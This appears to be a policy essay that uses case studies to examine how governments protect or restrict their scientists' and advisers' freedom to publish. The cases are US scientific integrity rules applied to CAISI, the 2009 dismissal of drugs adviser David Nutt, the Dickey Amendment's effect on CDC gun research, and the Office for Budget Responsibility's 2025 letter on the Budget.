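Federal agencies have scientific integrity policies, which are internal rules against distorting or suppressing their scientists' work. NIST has one, and a 2008 Commerce Department order on public communications also covers its staff. The 2008 order gives special protection to "fundamental research communications", meaning official communications about research results that scientists would ordinarily publish. Managers must still approve written material in advance, but they may not refuse because of what the research implies for policy, budgets or management.

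The protection doesn't cover classified or proprietary information, which matters for CAISI because the results of testing an unreleased model may be both. It also doesn't apply to communications that discuss policy. A CAISI scientist has a good claim to publish a paper on how to measure uplift, but would need the ordinary political clearance to add a paragraph about licensing. The order granting the protection binds managers inside the department and gives them no authority to overrule the White House. The reported reason for the halt was security, which the order accepts as a ground for secrecy, so staff who suspected another motive would have had to prove it.

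In a January 2021 memorandum, President Biden tried to strengthen the system by telling agencies to review their policies and to put a senior career official, who would normally stay on under a new president, in charge of scientific integrity. President Trump's order of 23 May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", reversed much of this. Until agencies wrote new policies, they had to return to the ones in force on the day before Biden took office. This left the 2008 Commerce order in place but removed the basis for changes that agencies had made under Biden's memorandum.

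Parts of the 2025 order favour publication. It lists nine qualities of good science, including transparency, reproducibility and openness about error and uncertainty. It requires agencies to release the data and models behind findings that affect important decisions, and to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific views. CAISI's evaluations of advanced models seem to be the kind of work the order was meant to cover. But the duty to release data has exceptions for national security and confidential business information, which again apply to most of what CAISI learns from developers.

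The order also changed who enforces the rules. Each agency head must make a senior appointee, defined in the order as a political appointee, responsible for handling alleged violations. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter objecting that officials could use this power to punish research they disliked. The administration replied that it was only asking for ordinary good practice, and few scientists would object to the nine qualities themselves. But if someone at CAISI complains that political officials have suppressed a report, another political official will decide whether the complaint has merit. Kratsios, whose office wrote the government-wide guidance on the order, was also one of the two men whom Lutnick reportedly asked to help run the center.

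Staff have somewhat better protection under the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, because the President can't repeal a statute by order. The Act covers federal employees who disclose censorship of research or technical information, if they reasonably believe the censorship breaks the law or will cause a serious abuse, such as a substantial and specific danger to public safety. They can take classified material to an inspector general, but not to a newspaper. The Act forbids retaliation against the employee but doesn't require anyone to publish the censored report.

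## The dismissal of the British drugs adviser David Nutt, 2009

In Britain in 2009, a minister accused a scientific adviser of campaigning, an accusation nobody had made against CAISI's staff when the White House reportedly halted the center's reports. *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) reported on 30 October that the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, had dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), saying he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's advice. The day before, a charity had published a lecture in which Nutt ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than several illegal drugs and criticised ministers for overruling the council on cannabis.

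### A council with a duty to recommend

Parliament created the council through the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, so unlike AISI, it is a statutory body. The Act sorts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, which determine the maximum penalties. In 2009, the maximum prison sentence for possession was seven years for a class A drug, five for class B and two for class C.

The council must keep drug misuse under review and advise ministers on the measures it thinks they should take, "whether or not involving alteration of the law". It therefore has a legal duty to recommend policy. Ministers must consult it before they ask Parliament to move a drug from one class to another, but they don't have to follow its advice. The Home Secretary appoints at least 20 members and picks the chair. The 1971 Act gave the chair no fixed term and set no limits on the grounds for dismissal. The scientists on the council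 were unpaid and mostly had jobs elsewhere. Nutt, a psychiatrist and professor at Imperial College London, became chair in October 2008, according to the ACMD's *Annual Report*.

The dispute over cannabis had begun earlier. The government moved the drug from class B to class C in 2004, and in 2007 it asked the council whether to keep it there, given public concern about stronger varieties. Times Higher Education's *Reefer madness* quotes the council's 2008 answer that a majority of members thought cannabis should stay in class C, based on its harmfulness. Jacqui Smith, then Home Secretary, accepted all of the council's 21 recommendations except those on classification. She cited public perception, the needs of the police and the case for caution, and cannabis returned to class B in January 2009. Charles Clarke, an earlier Labour Home Secretary, said in the BBC's *More advisers may go in drugs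 row* that the Prime Minister, Gordon Brown, had caused the trouble by announcing a change before the council had considered the matter.

### What Nutt said, and in what capacity

Nutt first clashed with ministers in early 2009, over his editorial in a pharmacology journal comparing the dangers of ecstasy with those of horse riding. Smith told MPs that his comments "went beyond the scientific advice that I expect from him", as Corbyn reported. The government's chief scientific adviser then wrote to Smith expressing concern about her criticism.

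Nutt gave the lecture in July, and the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies published it in October as *Estimating drug harms* (Nutt, 2009). He described how he and three colleagues had scored 20 substances on nine kinds of harm, covering physical damage, dependence and effects on society, and averaged the scores. The publisher's summary lists alcohol fifth, behind heroin, cocaine, barbiturates and methadone. Tobacco came ninth and cannabis 11th, while LSD and ecstasy, both class A drugs, came 14th and 18th.

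Nutt called cannabis harmful but thought ministers had exaggerated the danger. Cannabis smokers, he said, were about 2.6 times as likely as non-smokers to have a psychotic-like experience, whereas tobacco smokers were 20 times as likely to get lung cancer. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the number of people harmed also depends on how common each illness is among non-smokers. He also estimated that preventing one episode of schizophrenia would mean stopping about 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis, a figure that does take into account how common the illness is.

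Nutt also disputed Smith's reading of public opinion. In a poll for the council, 58 per cent of people wanted cannabis in class A or B, but 68 per cent wanted the penalty for possession kept at the class C level or removed. He concluded that people wanted the law to deter cannabis users without punishing them. This argument involves no pharmacology, so a minister might reasonably feel that she could judge it without advice from a psychiatrist.

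The quarrel was partly about whether Nutt had spoken for himself or for the council. Johnson wrote in the dismissal letter that a chair "cannot avoid appearing to implicate the Council". Garside replied in *Open letter to the Home Secretary* that the charity he ran had invited Nutt as an Imperial College professor, had publicised him as one, and had never heard him mention his role as chair. The printed lecture supports the first two points, since Nutt signed it with his university title. But he used "we" for the council throughout, as in "our third cannabis report" and "we have other drugs to review", so a listener could easily have thought he was speaking for the council, though he never claimed to be.

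### Is a harm ranking a measurement?

Some of what Nutt presented was measurement, such as a study of Scottish newspapers in the 1990s which found that they had reported 26 of 28 deaths linked to ecstasy but only one of 265 linked to paracetamol. But the ranking was a risk judgement, because experts supplied the scores and somebody had to decide which harms to include and how much each should count. Nutt described the nine categories as "arbitrary" but sensible, and said that his group had not yet agreed on weights for them.

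The weight given to each kind of harm can reverse a ranking. Suppose experts give drug X 3 points for physical harm, 1 for dependence and 1 for social harm, and give drug Y 1, 2 and 3. Drug Y is worse by 6 points to 5. If physical harm counts double, drug X is worse by 8 to 7. In November 2010 Nutt and two colleagues published a new ranking in *The Lancet*, with 16 criteria and explicit weights, and alcohol rose from fifth place to first. It came first largely because of the harm drinkers do to others. Heroin, crack cocaine and methamphetamine did more harm to their users. How high alcohol should rank therefore depends partly on whether the law should protect people from themselves, which is a question of values.

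The ranking came close to being a policy recommendation because Nutt believed that Parliament had meant a drug's class under the Act to reflect its relative harm. On that reading, if cannabis does less harm than the drugs in class B, it belongs in class C. Smith could accept the ranking and still reject this conclusion, because she thought that class should also depend on public perception and policing. Nutt also made explicit recommendations. He suggested class A for drugs that ranked above alcohol and class C for those below tobacco, and he wanted the government to stop treating alcohol and tobacco as though they were not drugs.

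The council existed to propose policies, which AISI's founders never asked AISI to do. Nutt therefore stayed within the council's mandate when he recommended one. Johnson objected because Nutt did so in public after ministers had decided otherwise.

### Johnson's argument and Nutt's reply

Johnson defended the dismissal in a letter to the *Guardian*, in television interviews and in the Commons. His argument had three general premises and a factual one:

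1. An adviser's job is to give ministers advice.
2. Ministers make the decision, and may consider more than the science.
3. An adviser who campaigns against that decision cannot keep the post.
4. Nutt campaigned against the government's decisions on cannabis and ecstasy.

Nutt agreed that he should advise ministers but didn't think they were his only audience. He told Nature that his dismissal suggested the government was intolerant and did not want a public debate. In the lecture he had argued that young people learn about drugs partly from the law, and stop believing official warnings if a drug's class doesn't match its harm. The Act gives his view some support, since the council's duties include advising on how to educate the public about the dangers of drugs.

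He didn't dispute the second premise either, but wanted ministers to be honest about their reasons. Nutt (2009) argued in *Governments should get real on drugs* that if a policy rests on a moral view, politicians should say so and not disguise it as science. Johnson could have done this without changing the law. Instead he told MPs that following Nutt's advice would have been irresponsible if more young people had then used cannabis. Jones (2009), a Labour MP, pointed out in *Scientific Advice and Government*, a letter to Johnson, that the share of 16- to 24-year-olds using cannabis had fallen from 25.3 to 18 per cent while the drug was in class C. Nutt was more cautious, and said in the lecture that nobody knew whether the change of class had caused the fall.

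The disagreement was over the third premise, and Johnson gave two versions of it. Times Higher Education's *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* quotes him as saying that Nutt could not be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". But according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*, he told the Commons that Nutt's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy". Jones objected that criticising a policy is different from campaigning against it. The second version is much stricter, because an adviser who repeats rejected advice in public inevitably implies that the minister made a mistake. Under that rule, the council's members could have spoken freely about cannabis only until Smith made her decision.

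The first version is easier to defend. Ministers need to talk to a chief adviser in confidence, which is hard if they expect the adviser to attack them publicly soon afterwards. Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt’s Resignation?* (2009) added that Nutt had accepted the terms of the job when he took it. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, agreed with Nutt about the evidence, calling it "absolutely clear cut" in the BBC's *Minister 'appalled' by Nutt exit*. But he thought the breakdown of trust with Johnson made it difficult for Nutt to stay.

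Johnson's evidence supports a charge of persistent criticism better than one of campaigning. Nutt returned to the subject several times in a year, and boasted in the lecture that on ecstasy "we, the scientists, won the intellectual argument". This goes further than stating a recommendation once. But he used a journal and an academic lecture, mostly restated what the council had already published, and did not organise a petition or lobby MPs to reverse the decision.

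Johnson also called the horse-riding comparison political rather than scientific, and said that few children in his constituency were in danger of falling off a horse while thousands were at risk from drugs. Nutt was comparing the risk to each participant, while Johnson was considering how many people were exposed, and a minister has good reason to care about both.

### The resignations

Two council members, the chemist Les King and the pharmacist Marion Walker, resigned within days. The others met Johnson on 10 November, and he agreed to write to the whole council with his reasons whenever he rejected its advice. Three more resigned after the meeting, bringing the total to five (Henderson and Ford, *Three more members of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*). Polly Taylor, the council's veterinary expert, resigned in March 2010 and wrote that Johnson had dismissed Nutt for a lecture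 that repeated the council's own advice.

These departures mattered legally as well as symbolically. The Act required the council to include people with experience of six named fields, including pharmacy and veterinary medicine, and ministers could not ban a new drug without consulting the council. Parliament removed the list of fields in 2011. AISI's scientists would have less leverage if they resigned in protest, because no law obliges a minister to consult them before acting.

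Brown and the Conservatives' home affairs spokesman backed Johnson, while the Liberal Democrats attacked him. Nutt had contradicted a view of drugs that both large parties shared, so staying neutral between them would not have prevented his dismissal. In January 2010 he launched a drugs committee independent of government, with initial funding from a hedge fund manager. This let him speak freely, but ministers had no duty to consult him.

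### The 2010 Principles

More than 20 senior scientists signed an open letter proposing rules for the treatment of advisers. According to the British Ecological Society's *Row over Scientific Independence Continues*, they wanted the government to accept that disagreeing with policy in public could not be grounds for dismissal. In its draft of December 2009, the government instead asked ministers and advisers to "work together to reach a shared position". Harris, an MP who had advised the scientists, thought this would make matters worse (*Principled stand*, 2009), presumably because an adviser who must reach a shared position would find it hard to announce a different one.

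Ministers dropped that phrase from the final text, the *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010). Its main terms are as follows:

- **Academic freedom.** The government should respect it, and advisers may publish and present their research.
- **Independence.** Advisers should be free from political interference, and may deal with the media on their own account, as long as they make clear in what capacity they speak.
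- **Public disagreement.** Advisers may make their advice public even when it conflicts with government policy, subject to normal confidentiality. Ministers should not prejudge the advice, and should explain publicly why they reject it.
- **Mutual trust.** Advisers should respect ministers' democratic right to decide, and neither side should act to undermine the trust between them.

Under these terms Nutt could have repeated the council's view on cannabis in public lectures, though he would have had to make clearer whether he was speaking for himself or for the council. Brown would have been wrong to signal his decision before the council reported. But the last term might still have allowed the dismissal, since Johnson's complaint was that he had lost trust in Nutt. Corbyn (2010), in *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*, reported that ministers kept that term despite protests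 from eminent academics. The Principles don't define trust. Complaints go to the government's own scientific advisers and, in serious cases, to the science minister, none of whom has the power to reinstate an adviser.

According to UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009), the Commons science committee had asked for the Principles to become part of the Ministerial Code, the Prime Minister's rules for ministers. The May 2010 version of the Code instead included a weaker instruction that ministers have regard to them. The government's web page for the Principles, *Scientific advice to government* (2010), shows no revision since publication, though officials replaced the more detailed companion code for advisory committees in 2021. Neither the Principles nor the companion code stops ministers from choosing advisers who are unlikely to disagree with them.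 In 2019 the criminologist Alex Stevens resigned from the drugs council over what the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Professor David Nutt* (2019) calls ministerial interference. He had complained that ministers were vetting applicants for their political views.

### An outside adviser and a civil servant

The Principles cover members of advisory committees and other independent experts. They expressly exclude employed advisers and civil servants, who have their own codes, including the Civil Service Code. An independent scientist can therefore have the right to do something that would be misconduct for a scientist employed by the government.

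| Situation | Expert on an outside advisory board | Salaried civil servant |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Free to publish | Needs permission to publish official work |
| Saying publicly that ministers rejected the advice | Allowed, subject to confidentiality | Not allowed without authorisation |
| Talking to journalists | A right, independently of the government | Needs ministerial authority |
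| Timing of publication | The advisory body decides, after discussing it with the government | Ministers or senior officials decide |
| Losing the post | The minister can usually end the appointment | Employment law gives some protection against unfair dismissal |

Outside experts speak for themselves, and much of the value of their advice to government comes from that independence. Civil servants speak for a department whose statements ministers must answer for in Parliament, and they need to keep the trust of the next government. These are good reasons for different rules on commenting on policy, but weaker reasons for different rules on publishing evidence, because a test result is just as useful to the public when a salaried official produced it. Nutt lost an unpaid post and kept his professorship, whereas an official who speaks out risks their salary.

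Most AISI staff fall in the right-hand column. If Burnham had refused to publish the directors' letter in November 2026, the Principles would not have entitled the directors to release it. A professor on an outside board that gave Burnham the same warning could have relied on the Principles to make it public, unless it contained confidential material, such as a developer's unreleased results. A university researcher who works part-time on AISI's payroll is harder to place, because the Principles exclude employed advisers but don't address people who are also employed elsewhere.

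## The ban on gun-control advocacy at the US Centers for Disease Control

British ministers dismissed an adviser they regarded as a campaigner. In 1996 the US Congress had a similar complaint about a whole research programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and attached a condition to the programme's budget. The condition, known as the Dickey Amendment, forbade the CDC to advocate gun control. It did not mention research, but the agency did very little research on gun violence for the next two decades.

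### The complaint against the CDC

The CDC began funding studies of firearm injuries in the 1980s, and in 1992 it set up the National Center for Injury Prevention and Control. The center's director, Mark Rosenberg, told Texas Public Radio (2018) that science had greatly reduced deaths in car crashes without banning cars, and that his staff had hoped to do the same for guns.

The best-known of these studies, published in 1993 by Arthur Kellermann and his colleagues, compared homes where someone had been killed with the homes of similar neighbours. It found that keeping a gun was associated with a risk of homicide about 2.7 times as high. The economist John Lott, who argues that gun ownership deters crime, told a House subcommittee in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (Lott, 2019) that people in danger are more likely to arm themselves, so the gun may be a sign of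 the danger and not its cause. Matching neighbours by age, sex and race doesn't remove that problem.

Gun-rights groups also accused the center of campaigning. According to NRA-ILA (1999), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the center had given a grant to a foundation whose newsletter urged readers to tell their representatives that they supported gun laws and to "organize a picket at gun manufacturing sites". Rosenberg had said in 1994 that people needed to see guns differently, as they had learned to see cigarettes. He said smoking had once been glamorous and was now "dirty, deadly, and banned". In the full quotation, in Mother Jones, those words describe smoking, but a gun owner could easily conclude that he wanted the same for guns.

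Reason's *Public Health Pot Shots* made the broader charge that every firearm study the CDC had funded since 1985 favoured stricter control. A CDC spokeswoman denied that the agency was trying to eliminate guns. Not all the critics were lobbyists. *Research on Gun Deaths and Injuries*, a letter published in the Los Angeles Times in July 1996, noted that two doctors' groups, a medical journal editor and a criminologist had testified against the research.

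Some members of Congress wanted to abolish the center. Congress instead passed a clause by Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican who called himself the NRA's "point man". The clause said that no money for injury prevention and control at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took away $2.6 million, the amount the center had spent on firearm studies the year before. Lockwood (2018), in *Arkansan ushered in guns-research curbs, came to regret 1990s push that halted*, reports that Congress later restored the money but reserved it for research on brain injuries.

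### How a ban on advocacy restricted research

Federal rules already barred the CDC from lobbying with public money, as firearms researchers pointed out in a newspaper article quoted by Physics Today. The amendment added the word "promote", which Congress didn't define. It was therefore unclear whether publishing a finding that guns make homes more dangerous counted as promoting gun control, since campaigners could use the finding whatever the researcher intended. Kellermann later wrote that nobody in the government was willing to risk a career or the agency's funding to find out. The members of Congress who wrote the next budget would decide, and they had just removed the exact sum that the research cost.

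Rosenberg told Lockwood that CDC officials feared losing money for other work they badly needed to do. He had left the agency years earlier, so his account is more reliable for 1996 than for what his successors thought. The Federalist (2018) replied that the CDC's budget tripled between 1996 and 2010, which makes the fear look exaggerated. But officials at a growing agency can still worry about one of its centers, especially one that Congress has recently tried to close.

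The wording, the lost money and the fear all came in 1996, so we can't tell from that year alone how much each mattered. Congress and the White House later changed one at a time, which helps to separate their effects.

In 2009 a branch of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, paid for a study of whether carrying a gun affects the risk of being shot in an assault. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research* recounts that Congress then extended the ban, with the same wording, to the whole health department, including NIH, in 2012. Yet by Lott's count, federal spending on firearm research rose from $1.9 million a year in 2011–14 to $10.8 million in 2015–18, and 89 per cent of the later money came from NIH. The wording alone doesn't stop an agency that wants to fund research from doing so.

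After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, President Obama told health agencies that the clause restricted advocacy, not research. Congressional Digest reports that the CDC still hesitated, partly because it lacked funds and partly, some believed, because it feared a backlash. It did study shootings in Wilmington, Delaware, and in 2015 recommended measures such as job support and life-skills training. None of these proposals was a gun law, but Lott complained that they too reflected the politics of the administration that had paid for them.

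In February 2018, after a shooting at a Florida high school, Health Secretary Alex Azar also said that the CDC could do the research. A month later Congress agreed in a report accompanying a spending law, but it left the amendment in place and provided no new money. Researchers told PolitiFact that calling this a repeal would go too far.

For 2020 Congress gave the CDC and NIH $12.5 million each for research on gun violence, but left the amendment in force with its wording unchanged. The CDC returned to the subject on a large scale. HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* puts the CDC's awards for 2020–22 at $49 million.

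These episodes suggest that lost funding and fear caused most of the harm to the CDC's gun research. The ban's wording mattered mainly because it was vague enough to justify the fear. NIH is an imperfect comparison, though, since it had a much larger budget and Congress had never punished it for studying guns.

Dickey was at first pleased that the research had ended, but he later regretted it. He and Rosenberg became friends, and in a joint 2015 article they called for a dramatic increase in federal funding. They wanted to keep the ban on advocacy to reassure gun owners about how the CDC would spend the money. Rosenberg later explained in The Politic's *The Right to Research* that the ban also protected members of Congress who supported the research but didn't want voters to think they were promoting gun control.

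### Funding and publications before and after

Estimates of federal spending differ widely. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, gives a much lower figure than Lott for the years after the ban, perhaps because they disagree about which broader studies of suicide or alcohol to include. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the most recent figures in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*. They also note that the Justice Department's research agency, which the amendment didn't cover, kept funding firearm studies throughout.

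| Period | Federal money for firearm research | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the amendment | $2.6 million, CDC only | Lockwood |
| 2005–15 | Under $0.5 million a year | The Trace |
| 2008–14 | $3 million a year | Lott |
| 2015–18 | $10.8 million a year | Lott |
| 2020–22 | $33.5 million a year from NIH, $16.3 million from the CDC and $2.1 million from the Justice Department's agency | Lin and colleagues |

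The best long series on publications is by Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*. They searched a large database for American research on gun violence and measured it as a share of all papers in the same fields. They then used joinpoint regression, a method that looks for the years in which a trend changes direction. Within each stretch of years, the model is

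log(*Nₜ*) = α + β*t* + log(*Tₜ*),

where *Nₜ* is the number of gun papers in year *t* and *Tₜ* the number of all papers. The share then changes by 100(e^β − 1) per cent a year. It grew by 17.8 per cent a year from 1984 to 1996, showed no clear trend until 2002, fell by 8.4 per cent a year until 2011, and then grew by 20.4 per cent a year. Nine years of falling at that rate cut the share by a little over half.

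Lott objects that research never declined. He counted articles on firearms in medical journals and found about as many in 2012 as in 1996. But he also reports that the total number of medical articles grew by 133 per cent over those years, so the share on firearms fell by about 57 per cent. The two sides therefore mostly agree about what happened. Lott's count is good evidence against the claim that researchers abandoned the subject, but the falling share suggests that firearms research stopped growing while other medical research continued to grow.

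It is much harder to show that the amendment was the cause. Growth stopped in 1996, which fits that explanation, but the decline began only six years later. Chien and colleagues suggest that the effect built up slowly, because papers appear years after the grants that pay for them, and they say only that the amendment "may" explain the fall. Gun homicides had also dropped sharply during the 1990s, which could have made the subject seem less urgent. The recovery is also hard to explain by federal funding, because it began in 2011, before Obama's directive and just as Congress was extending the ban to NIH. Lott attributes the recovery to private donors, and found that only 3.2 per cent of firearm papers from 1992 to 2013 acknowledged federal money. That figure probably understates the government's importance, since a few expensive federal studies can produce data that many other researchers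 use, but it suggests that the amendment's direct effect on the number of papers was small.

The results after 2020 need similar caution. HealthDay reports that publications rose by 86 per cent between 2017–19 and 2020–22, and clinical trials by 90 per cent. But publications were growing by 20.4 per cent a year before the new money, and that rate would have produced a rise of about 75 per cent in three years. This comparison is rough because the two studies count papers differently. Shootings also surged in 2020, which may have prompted more research. There is much stronger evidence that the CDC stopped funding the research, and started again when Congress paid for it, than there is about the effect on the field as a whole.

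### The injury center in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the research faced a threat largely unrelated to the amendment. In its budget request, the Trump administration proposed abolishing the injury center and two other parts of the CDC, arguing that states could do the work better (CT Mirror (2026)). Congress rejected the proposal. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the agreement for 2026 kept NIH's firearm research at its 2024 level.

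The center survived, but its staff fell from more than 700 in January 2025 to fewer than 400, according to Safe States Alliance's *Safe States Applauds Bipartisan Call for Secretary Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2026). The alliance represents people who work in injury prevention and was asking for more hiring. A CDC staff union listed about 50 programmes at the agency, some of them in injury prevention, that had money from Congress but almost no staff to spend it (The Pulse of NH's *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts*). The health department replied that the CDC was still meeting its responsibilities. So an administration can slow research without a ban or a budget cut. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee also voted 34 to 28, along party lines, to approve a bill for 2027 that would cut the CDC's work on gun violence (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House bill puts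 $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC*).

### Was Congress entitled to respond?

Defenders of the amendment say officials took a side in a dispute over a constitutional right and used gun owners' taxes to do it. Chris Cox, the NRA's chief lobbyist, said his group did not oppose legitimate medical science but objected to the CDC "promoting the idea that gun ownership was a disease". NRA-ILA (2019) added that Americans expect their taxes to serve the general welfare rather than the ambitions of whoever holds power. Congress decides how the CDC spends its money, and it would be strange to make Congress keep funding a campaign it opposed.

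The newsletter is the critics' best evidence. A call to picket factories is advocacy by any reasonable definition, and the center isn't excused for paying for it just because a grantee wrote it. Rosenberg's remark about cigarettes is weaker evidence because he named no law, but the head of a research center should have foreseen how people would take it. The complaint that all the studies reached similar conclusions proves little by itself, since studies of smoking mostly do too. To show bias, critics had to find errors in the research or good proposals that the center had rejected for political reasons. Lott at least tried to find errors when he criticized Kellermann's study.

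Congress was entitled to forbid the use of public money for pickets. It could have recovered the grant and told the center not to make another like it. Instead it cut a sum equal to the entire budget for firearm studies, which punished the researchers for the newsletter's contents. Dickey told NPR many years later that "it wasn't necessary that all research stop", but if he also thought so in 1996, the budget cut was a bad way to express it.

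### Drafting a narrower ban

Suppose Congress had wanted to stop the newsletter and keep the research. It might have written this:

> The agency may not use its funds, directly or through grants, to urge legislators or the public to support or oppose a firearms law, or to organise petitions, protests or boycotts about firearms. This section does not restrict collecting data, conducting or funding research, publishing methods and results (including results on a law's effects), or answering questions from Congress.

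The two versions treat some likely cases differently.

| Activity | The 1996 wording | The narrower ban |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a newsletter that calls for pickets | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Publishing a count of gun deaths | Allowed | Expressly protected |
| Publishing a finding that a gun in the home raises the risk of homicide | Probably allowed, but open to attack as promotion | Expressly protected |
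| Publishing an estimate of how far a permit law reduced killings | Doubtful | Expressly protected |
| A director's speech comparing guns to cigarettes | Doubtful | Allowed, unless it urges support for a law |
| Urging Congress to relax gun laws | Allowed | Forbidden |

The last row shows that the original clause is one-sided as well as vague. It forbids advocacy only for gun control, so a CDC official could have campaigned for looser gun laws without breaking it. If Congress similarly told CAISI not to "promote AI regulation", its staff would be free to argue that regulation is unnecessary, but might be unsure whether they could still report that a model's safeguards usually fail.

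Defenders of the 1996 wording could object that any list leaves gaps. An official who wanted to turn the public against guns could give the cigarette speech every week without mentioning laws. That is a real weakness, but Congress could reduce it by adding to the list when someone finds a new way around it. A broad word like "promote" covers such speeches, but it leaves researchers to guess what else it covers.

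Cautious officials would also need a source of advice, so the clause could let the agency request a written ruling from the auditors at the Government Accountability Office. It could also limit the penalty to repaying what the agency had misspent. Congress could still cut the research budget the following year, since one Congress can't bind the next. But its members would find it harder to present the cut as a penalty for advocacy if the auditors had found no advocacy.

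## A forecaster barred from policy advice and an investigator required to give it

Congress restricted the CDC through a spending bill, after the dispute over its gun research had begun. Legislatures can also decide how far a body may go in advocacy when they write its founding law. British law forbids the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the economy and the public finances, from considering any policies except the government's own. American law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, to propose changes and argue for them. Both are statutory bodies, unlike AISI, and both were involved in political disputes within the same two weeks of late 2025.

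### What the OBR must do and may not do

Until 2010, chancellors of the exchequer (Britain's finance ministers) issued the official forecasts themselves, and critics suspected them of choosing numbers that made their plans look affordable. That year the new chancellor, George Osborne, gave the job to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and Parliament later set out its duties in the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*. The OBR must examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. It must also publish forecasts at least twice a year, judge whether the government is likely to meet its own targets for borrowing and debt, and explain the main assumptions and risks.

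The Act gives the OBR "complete discretion" over how it does this, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. The Treasury can issue guidance on matters such as timing, but not on methods. The OBR says on its website that it also decides what its publications contain and what research it does.

This freedom matters because a forecast depends heavily on judgement. In November 2025 the OBR lowered its estimate of future productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which alone created a gap of about £16 billion in the public finances. Nobody can measure future productivity, and a chancellor who controlled the method would have had a strong motive to delay the change.

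The OBR must take the government's policies into account, but "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". This prevents it from comparing options as well as recommending them. For example, it may say how much the government's new tax will raise, but not that a different tax would raise the same amount with less harm to growth.

The bar also keeps the OBR from checking the costings in opposition parties' manifestos. The official Dutch forecaster, the CPB, does check them. OBR's *Are you allowed to scrutinise and certify opposition party manifesto policies* explains that Parliament discussed the idea in 2014 and that a Treasury review in 2015 recommended leaving the law unchanged. The OBR therefore never has to tell voters just before an election that one party's costings are wrong. But voters lose an impartial comparison when it would be most useful, and the governing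 party can quote official costings of its plans while its rivals can't.

The Chancellor appoints the OBR's chair and the two other members who are responsible for the forecasts. They can each serve up to two five-year terms. The Commons Treasury Committee must consent to each appointment and dismissal, so a chancellor who dislikes their forecasts can't dismiss them alone, whereas Alan Johnson needed nobody's consent to dismiss David Nutt.

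In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast, and the missing forecast added to investors' alarm. By the time Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, going without a forecast could do a government as much political damage as a bad one. The Act requires the OBR to assess any fiscally significant measures the government announces.

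### The letter about the November 2025 Budget

Rachel Reeves, the Labour Chancellor, was due to present a Budget on 26 November 2025. On 4 November she gave a speech about weak productivity and its cost to the public finances, and most listeners took it as preparation for tax rises. On 14 November the media reported that she would not raise income tax rates, because the OBR's forecast had improved.

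The OBR prepares a forecast in several rounds and shares each with the Treasury. It publishes the schedule, as in OBR's *November 2025 forecast timetable* (2025), but it had never published the results of the early rounds until two days after the Budget, when its chair, Richard Hughes, disclosed them in a letter to the Treasury Committee. According to Scottish Financial News' *OBR chair reveals Chancellor knew of fiscal buffer before ‘black hole’ warning*, the OBR had finished forecasting the public finances without any new measures by 31 October. Inflation had raised expected tax receipts by enough to cover the £16 billion gap, and Reeves was on course to meet her target with £4.2 billion to spare. She therefore knew this when she gave her speech on 4 November.

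Hughes gave no opinion on taxes, but the letter was immediately useful to the opposition. In the Commons on 1 December, a critic of the government said that the explanation given to journalists on 14 November "was simply false", and that much of the tax increase had paid for welfare (exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate*, 2025). Ministers answered that £4.2 billion was too small a margin. That figure also didn't allow for the cost of the government's earlier decision to abandon welfare cuts. Both sides had a point, because Reeves did face a difficult Budget, but the forecast hadn't improved in the days before the media reported that it had.

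Most of the letter's content wasn't new. The £4.2 billion figure was in the long document the OBR published with the Budget. David Miles, a senior member of the OBR, agreed before the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that only the results of the first two rounds were new, and said the changes between rounds were small by historical standards. The letter had political force because it put dates next to the numbers, so anyone could compare what the Chancellor knew on a given day with what she and her officials were saying.

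Miles and his colleagues told the committee that they had published because they were seriously concerned about partial leaks and briefings. According to an MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *OBR*, Hughes had raised these concerns with the Treasury before the Budget, and the Treasury's most senior official had approved the information for release. Miles said of the improvement reported on 14 November that "it didn't exist". The OBR's position is easy to defend. If somebody misdescribes a body's findings in a way that suits the government, a correction will hurt the government but silence will help it, so neither is neutral, and the correction at least leaves the public better informed.

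Still, Hughes had to decide that this Budget deserved a letter when earlier ones had not, and such a decision invites questions about motive. Two days after the first debate, an MP suggested that the OBR publish a similar letter with every Budget (Parallel Parliament's *OBR* (2025)). Then no chair would have to judge whether a particular chancellor had misled people badly enough to need correcting.

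By then Hughes had resigned over a different matter. On Budget day, the OBR had accidentally made its forecast available online before Reeves gave her speech. Hughes apologised that day and took full responsibility in *Letter from Richard Hughes to Dame Meg Hillier MP* (Hughes, 2025). He resigned on 1 December, when the OBR published its investigation into the error. James Murray, a Treasury minister, told MPs that the investigation had found "more systemic issues" behind it. In her reply to Hughes, published by HM Treasury (2025), Reeves praised the OBR's "impartial and high-quality analysis" and promised to respect its independence.

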